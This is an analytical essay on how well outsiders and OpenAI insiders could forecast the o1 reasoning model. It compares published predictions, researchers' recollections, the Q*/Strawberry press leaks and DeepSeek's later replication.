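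In December Lambert changed his mind, arguing in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that OpenAI's publicity had led people to imagine a search procedure that didn't exist. Rush and Ritter's lecture had offered four possible explanations of how o1 worked: guessing and checking, process rewards, AlphaZero-style search, and learning to correct. Lambert now kept the first and last. In his view, o1 writes one long chain of thought, and OpenAI trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

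He also showed how OpenAI could have drawn its test-time plot without a dial:

1. Sample many answers to every problem.
2. Sort the answers into groups by length.
3. Calculate the accuracy of each group, making sure that every problem has enough answers in it.
4. Plot accuracy against length.

Without the condition in step 3, short answers would come mostly from easy problems and long answers from hard ones, so accuracy could appear to fall with length. The steps show that the plot is not evidence for search, but they don't show that OpenAI made the plot this way.

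Lambert's new account came partly from a better reading of old papers, but he could now also draw on his team's work on Tulu 3, a model trained with rewards for verifiable answers. When they trained it for longer than was useful, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that". By then, several companies had also released their own reasoning models, including an early version of R1. He still expected OpenAI to use other language models to find where a failed chain of reasoning went wrong and supply a better next step, but R1-Zero did not need this help.

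The discussion could easily mislead people, as a reader's comment under the December post shows. The reader had believed OpenAI's statement that o1 was a single model, and had seen that each published chain ran in one line from start to finish. Lambert's earlier posts then persuaded the reader that hidden search was quite possible.

Longer chains of thought, repeated sampling and branching search can all improve accuracy with more computation, so o1's published results were consistent with several methods. Outsiders could not tell from the earlier papers which of them o1 used.

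### The scores

The table leaves out the MATH forecasts because they were about a score rather than a method. A dash means the forecaster said nothing definite, and "known" means o1's release had already revealed the answer.

| Forecast | Direction | Mechanism | Timing | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, February 2023 | right | – | – | "huge", no figure |
| Hassabis, June 2023 | partly right | partly right: reinforcement learning, but with tree search | too early | – |
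| Villalobos, July 2023 | right | wrong: no further training | – | partly right: a good exchange rate |
| Lambert, November 2023 | partly right | partly right: reinforcement learning on reasoning, but with step rewards and trees | – | – |
| Davidson and colleagues, December 2023 | partly right | the parts, but not the combination | – | large gains, but not for this method |
| Lee, late 2023 | right | partly right: reinforcement learning, but with tree search | too late, for a broader goal | – |
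| Hassabis, February 2024 | right | partly right: as in 2023 | – | – |
| Patel, February 2024 | – | nearly right, as a possibility | – | – |
| Lambert, September 2024 | known | partly right: as in 2023, with a reward for the answer too | known | known |
| Lambert, December 2024 | known | mostly right | known | known |

Outsiders were most accurate about the general direction. Almost everyone who addressed it before the release expected models to improve with more computation at answer time, and Brown said so nineteen months ahead. Counting a few of these predictions as correct is generous, because "more computation" covered sampling and search as well as longer reasoning.

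Outsiders did worst on timing. No one gave a year for a language model that would reason at length, and of the two forecasts that implied a time, one was too early and the other too late. Outsiders did little better at predicting the size of the gains. Villalobos estimated how much extra computation would help a given model, but no one estimated how much a model trained to use it would gain.

Forecasters committed themselves most on the mechanism, and their errors about it were the most alike. Four of the forecasts from before the release named reinforcement learning and combined it with tree search, and Lambert added step rewards. None of these forecasts included the simpler version, in which a model writes one long chain of reasoning and is rewarded for the right answer.

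Seeing o1 did not make it much easier to predict when the next advance would come. The o3 model solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems of which earlier models had solved 2%. Tamay Besiroglu, who had helped create the benchmark, told The Decoder that he had thought that score was at least a year away. Like the people who forecast MATH scores in 2021, he had expected slower progress.

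## What OpenAI's researchers knew first

By about November 2023, ten months before the public saw o1, some of OpenAI's researchers had seen enough to believe that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought would work. Until then they had worked from much the same papers as outsiders, and some had drawn the same wrong conclusions.

The evidence for this history has two weaknesses. The researchers described their work in interviews only after it had succeeded, when doubts are easy to forget. News reports from the time rely mostly on anonymous sources.

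### The researchers' own accounts, 2021 to 2023

Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning. In an October 2024 talk on the OpenAI Forum, he showed slides from one of his first research meetings. He had asked GPT-3 how many kilograms of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 7-kilogram bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon. GPT-3 answered 46, which is the number of bags. When he told it to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and gave the correct total, 322. On another question, about the number of objects in a list, GPT-3 gave the right answer a probability of only 2% when it had to answer immediately.

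This was chain-of-thought prompting without worked examples, and it came before Google's January 2022 paper. But OpenAI was at most a few months ahead of published work on written reasoning. Parascandolo said he had joined three years before the talk, which dates the slides to about autumn 2021, and Google's scratchpad paper came out that November.

In late 2021, when Noam Brown was still working on games, he had a meal with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, which he recalls in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Brown had found that in poker, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, letting a program think before it acted helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Language models had no equally general way to think, and he told Sutskever that finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed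 one but thought it might not be that hard. Brown now says he was wrong. The problem was largely solved in two or three years, according to the summary of another interview on TubeGraph.

The hosts of the Latent Space podcast connect this conversation with GPT-Zero, a test-time compute project that Sutskever is rumoured to have run in 2021, though they call the rumour unconfirmed. When they asked Brown why Sutskever's attempt had failed, he replied that in many ways it hadn't failed. He said that Sutskever and others had some success with reinforcement learning and that the later work built on theirs. Brown also said that he read internal documents from 2022 and earlier after joining OpenAI, and that Sutskever had seen clearly what was needed.

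Hunter Lightman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2023 paper on step labels, joined the company in about the spring of 2022. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that he spent most of the next two and a half years trying to make models better at mathematics. Alex Wei, a core contributor to o1, told Scientific American in an interview about a later model that he belongs to OpenAI's mathematics team, MathGen, but his remark doesn't establish when the team began.

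Brown joined in the summer of 2023 to work on a general way to use more computation per answer. He found his new colleagues receptive, but for a different reason. Many of them were working on reinforcement learning because they expected to run out of training text before they ran out of computing power. They mainly wanted models that learned more from the same data, rather than models that thought more at answer time.

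The researchers also wanted models that could notice a mistake and try another approach, and they discussed at length how to achieve this. Brown told Sequoia Capital that they eventually decided to let the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline". Models then began to correct themselves, though nobody had designed them to. Lightman remembers a newly trained model that scored higher on mathematics tests than any of his colleagues' purpose-built systems. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong and reconsider. He had never expected to see this from a model that writes one token at a time.

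Brown says he became convinced in October or November 2023. Neither he nor Lightman gives the model's score. Lightman also does not say which tests he meant or whether the older systems included the process reward model OpenAI published that May.

### Q\* and Strawberry in the press

A version of the news leaked within weeks. On 16 November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room for a major advance. The board fired him the next day. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, and that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q\* could be a breakthrough.

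The parts of the story rest on different evidence:

- Two unnamed people told Reuters about the letter. Reuters did not see it. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* notes that The Verge had a single source who disputed the account.
- One unnamed person described what Q\* could do. With vast computing resources, it solved mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters could not verify this.
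- One unnamed person said that OpenAI had merged its "Code Gen" and "Math Gen" teams into a group that worked on reasoning. Several sources confirmed that the merged group existed.
- Altman himself, after his return, called the reports an "unfortunate leak", as The Decoder recounts. This is the only statement on the record, and it gives no details.

TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company* gives a second account, summarising an article in The Information. It credits Sutskever with leading the work and says the method let OpenAI train on computer-generated data.

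Brown's later testimony supports the timing of these reports but does little to support the claim about grade-school mathematics. That claim was puzzling even then, because GPT-4 could already solve nearly all such problems. The new model's ability was therefore interesting only if the model was much smaller than GPT-4 or had learned in a new way, and Reuters' source did not say which. The most useful clues were the computer-generated data, the problems with definite answers and the heavy use of computation. Together they fit the training method that DeepSeek later published, but they also fit tree search, which most outsiders thought was the explanation.

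Little more became public for eight months, until Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (July 2024) reported that Q\* had been renamed Strawberry. This article had stronger evidence than the first, because Reuters had seen an internal document in May as well as speaking to people. The document described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do, such as research on the web with little supervision, but not how it worked. Two people had watched demonstrations earlier that year in which Q\* answered hard science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could. Four others had heard OpenAI tell developers privately that much better reasoning was close.

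Unnamed sources told Reuters that Strawberry involved a special kind of post-training and that its method resembled STaR. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, commented on STaR's potential but had no knowledge of Strawberry. The comparison with STaR, made by one source two months before o1 was released, was the best public clue to the model's training until the release.

Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) responded coolly, noting that eight months after the first rumours, OpenAI's newest product was GPT-4o and human reasoning was still "somewhere on the horizon". OpenAI released o1 on 12 September, and *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) identified it as Strawberry. The link with Q\* no longer depends only on unnamed sources, because The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* describes Jerry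 Tworek, who led the o1 research, as having worked on the project under the names Q\*, Strawberry and o1.

### How sure the insiders were

Brown told Sequoia Capital that the general direction had seemed promising but that "the actual path to get here was never clear". Years of earlier research had gone into o1, and much of it had not worked out. He credited OpenAI's leaders with continuing to fund it. Lightman said he had been less convinced than Brown until he saw the high score and the backtracking. Ilge Akkaya, who had been at the company for five and a half years, said the approach was not obvious to her for a long time. She had first expected robotics to lead to general intelligence.

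At the OpenAI forum, a listener asked which approaches had failed. One speaker answered that there were probably hundreds, too many to list. Another, Ahmed El-Kishky, said the team had found more or less by accident that accuracy rises with thinking time.

Lightman was surprised by the backtracking. Like LeCun and Lambert, he had doubted that an ordinary language model could recover from its errors, although he had better information than either of them. Their doubt was evidently a natural conclusion to draw from the published results.

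The results did not convince everyone at OpenAI. According to Brown, the researchers argued over whether the method would work outside mathematics and how much computing power to take from other projects. One colleague, who thought OpenAI was making too much of the discovery, left for a rival laboratory before the release. When o1 came out, that laboratory turned its whole research programme towards reasoning. Brown heard this from the colleague and does not name the laboratory, so nobody can check it, but it suggests that researchers could see the internal evidence and still doubt its importance.

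OpenAI kept investing, and its reasoning team grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to the description of Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), an interview with the former OpenAI researcher Ashvin Nair. A gold medal at the informatics olympiad had felt reachable in 2022, according to the same description. Some insiders, then, expected the scores well before they had the method, much as Metaculus users did with MATH.

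### What inside knowledge was worth to a forecaster

OpenAI's staff had stronger base models than the public, more computing power than most laboratories, and a record of what had failed, and they saw the results first. Some of these advantages were more useful for prediction than others.

The base model mattered a great deal for building o1. Brown said that a model as weak as GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing from extra thinking. Latent Space's hosts claim in their notes that reasoning models could only have come after GPT-4, but Brown thought they could have come earlier, and he denied that better base models were the whole explanation. GPT-4 had been on sale since March 2023, so outsiders could measure how good it was without being able to train it, and insider access to the model would have changed a forecast very little.

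Outsiders knew that OpenAI had a lot of computing power, but not how much of it the company had decided to use on one method. A forecaster who knew that amount would have expected a serious test of the method, but would not have known the result.

Outsiders who guessed at how Q\* worked kept including tree search and step rewards. They would have had a strong reason to prefer a simpler explanation if they had known that a model trained to think for longer had beaten OpenAI's purpose-built systems. The public learned of comparable failures only in January 2025, when DeepSeek described its own unsuccessful trials.

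The new model's results were worth the most. Take the reader from earlier who gives reinforcement learning on chains of thought a 30% chance of working in very large models. Suppose such a model would beat the purpose-built systems and begin to backtrack 80% of the time if the method works at scale, and 10% of the time if early success is misleading. Seeing that result should raise the reader's estimate to

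$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.1}\approx 77\%$$

The Q\* story was much weaker evidence, because rumours of breakthroughs also surround projects that fail. If such a story would appear 60% of the time when the method works and 30% of the time when it doesn't, the same reader should become only 46% confident that the method works. These inputs are invented, but most reasonable changes to them would still leave a gap between the two answers.

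The table gives this in months for someone forecasting in November 2023. The figures are rough judgments, but the largest can't exceed ten, because o1 appeared ten months later.

| What insiders had | What it would have added | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger base models | Little that tests of GPT-4 did not show | Almost none |
| Computing power | The news that OpenAI was backing this method over others | Perhaps 2 to 4 months |
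| Records of failures | Reasons to drop tree search and step rewards | None on timing, about 14 months on the mechanism |
| A model that beat the older systems and backtracked | Strong evidence that the method worked | 8 to 10 months |
| Rising curves | An estimate of how large the gains would become | Unclear |

The low end of the fourth row is the time from November 2023 to the July 2024 report that compared Strawberry with STaR. The last row is unclear because nobody says in the interviews when OpenAI first drew the two curves it published with o1. Outsiders had made almost no forecasts of the size of the gains. The curves might have helped them most with that, because a curve suggests how much further a method will improve, while a single high score shows only that it works.

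### The same names on the papers and on o1

OpenAI's published list of o1 contributors shows how much public and inside knowledge overlap, which complicates any comparison between them.

| Paper | Authors | Also credited on o1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verifiers, 2021 | 12 | 7: Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju, Jerry Tworek, Mark Chen, Lukasz Kaiser, Mohammad Bavarian, Christopher Hesse |
| OpenAI's step labels, 2023 | 10 | 5: Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Ilya Sutskever, Karl Cobbe, Bowen Baker |
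| Google's chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | 9 | 1: Jason Wei |
| DeepMind's answer and step rewards, 2022 | 9 | 2: Francis Song, Jonathan Uesato |

Cobbe, Kosaraju, Lightman, Sutskever, Wei and Song are among the 21 "foundational contributors" to o1. Tworek, Chen and Kaiser are among its seven research leaders, with Tworek in overall charge. Uesato, the DeepMind paper's lead author, appears under safety evaluations.

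Readers of OpenAI's verifier papers were therefore following the future o1 team, but they saw only the work the team chose to publish. The 2023 paper left out training the generator, and the public learned nothing more about that step from OpenAI until it released o1.

The last two rows show movement the other way, to OpenAI. Wei wrote the best-known paper on chain of thought while at Google, and Song worked on DeepMind's experiment with rewards for final answers. Both brought their knowledge of this published work to OpenAI, and presumably some unpublished knowledge too. The list has well over a hundred names and does not match them to methods, so it does not show whose ideas went into o1.

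OpenAI's papers were less important to the recipe than the overlap suggests. Without them, the public would have lacked GSM8K and the idea of a learned verifier, but would still have had STaR, DeepMind's experiment and GRPO, which are closer to what DeepSeek did.

### Were the public papers enough?

The best argument that the published papers were enough is that OpenAI disclosed little about its method, yet Google offered a reasoning model three months after o1 and DeepSeek published R1 after four. The open literature already had nearly all the details of the method, including GRPO. The one ingredient missing from the papers, self-correction, emerged in training at both companies. If DeepSeek's estimate of what the R1-Zero run cost is right, money was not the main obstacle for a laboratory that already had a strong base model. DeepSeek also got good results by applying its training to a small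 Alibaba model that was available before o1.

However, even Lightman, who had written one of the papers, was unconvinced until he saw the new model. If he could not predict the result from the literature and OpenAI's unpublished failures, an outsider with only the literature could hardly have been confident of it. Nobody outside OpenAI had shown the method working in a model as strong as GPT-4. In the slides for his 2026 Stanford lecture, Brown goes from Google's papers on chain of thought and majority voting to o1, with no public work in between.

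On this view, the fast replication is evidence of how much other laboratories learned from o1's release. They learned that a long run of reinforcement learning on chains of thought would be worth the effort, which is the fact that takes the most resources to discover independently. DeepSeek's first attempts, with small models, failed. A team might well conclude from such failures alone that the idea is wrong, but knowing that someone else has succeeded gives it good reason to try again with a larger model. Brown's story of the rival laboratory that changed direction after the release also fits this view.

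Both arguments can be right because they address different questions. The first is about whether outsiders could build a reasoning model, and the papers seem to have been nearly sufficient for that. The second is about whether outsiders had reason to expect one. Sutskever's example complicates the second argument because he thought in 2021, before most of the relevant papers existed, that the problem might not be hard. He had some internal results by then, so his optimism doesn't show what the public evidence supported. Still, his example shows that a person could make the right bet long before the evidence was conclusive.

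The two sides would also have to agree on whether to count leaks. By July 2024, public reports described a secret OpenAI reasoning project that relied on post-training and resembled STaR. A forecast based on those reports would have used public information that came from insiders. Counting the leaks makes o1 look considerably more predictable in the two months before its release than the papers alone do.

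The disagreement about replication depends on when DeepSeek began its long runs. In February 2024 it was already applying reinforcement learning to mathematics, but only with short answers. If it began the long runs before o1's release on 12 September 2024, it was already working towards a reasoning model using only public work. If it began them afterwards, R1 is partly a product of o1's release, and the four-month gap between the two models is much weaker evidence of what researchers could have learned from the papers.
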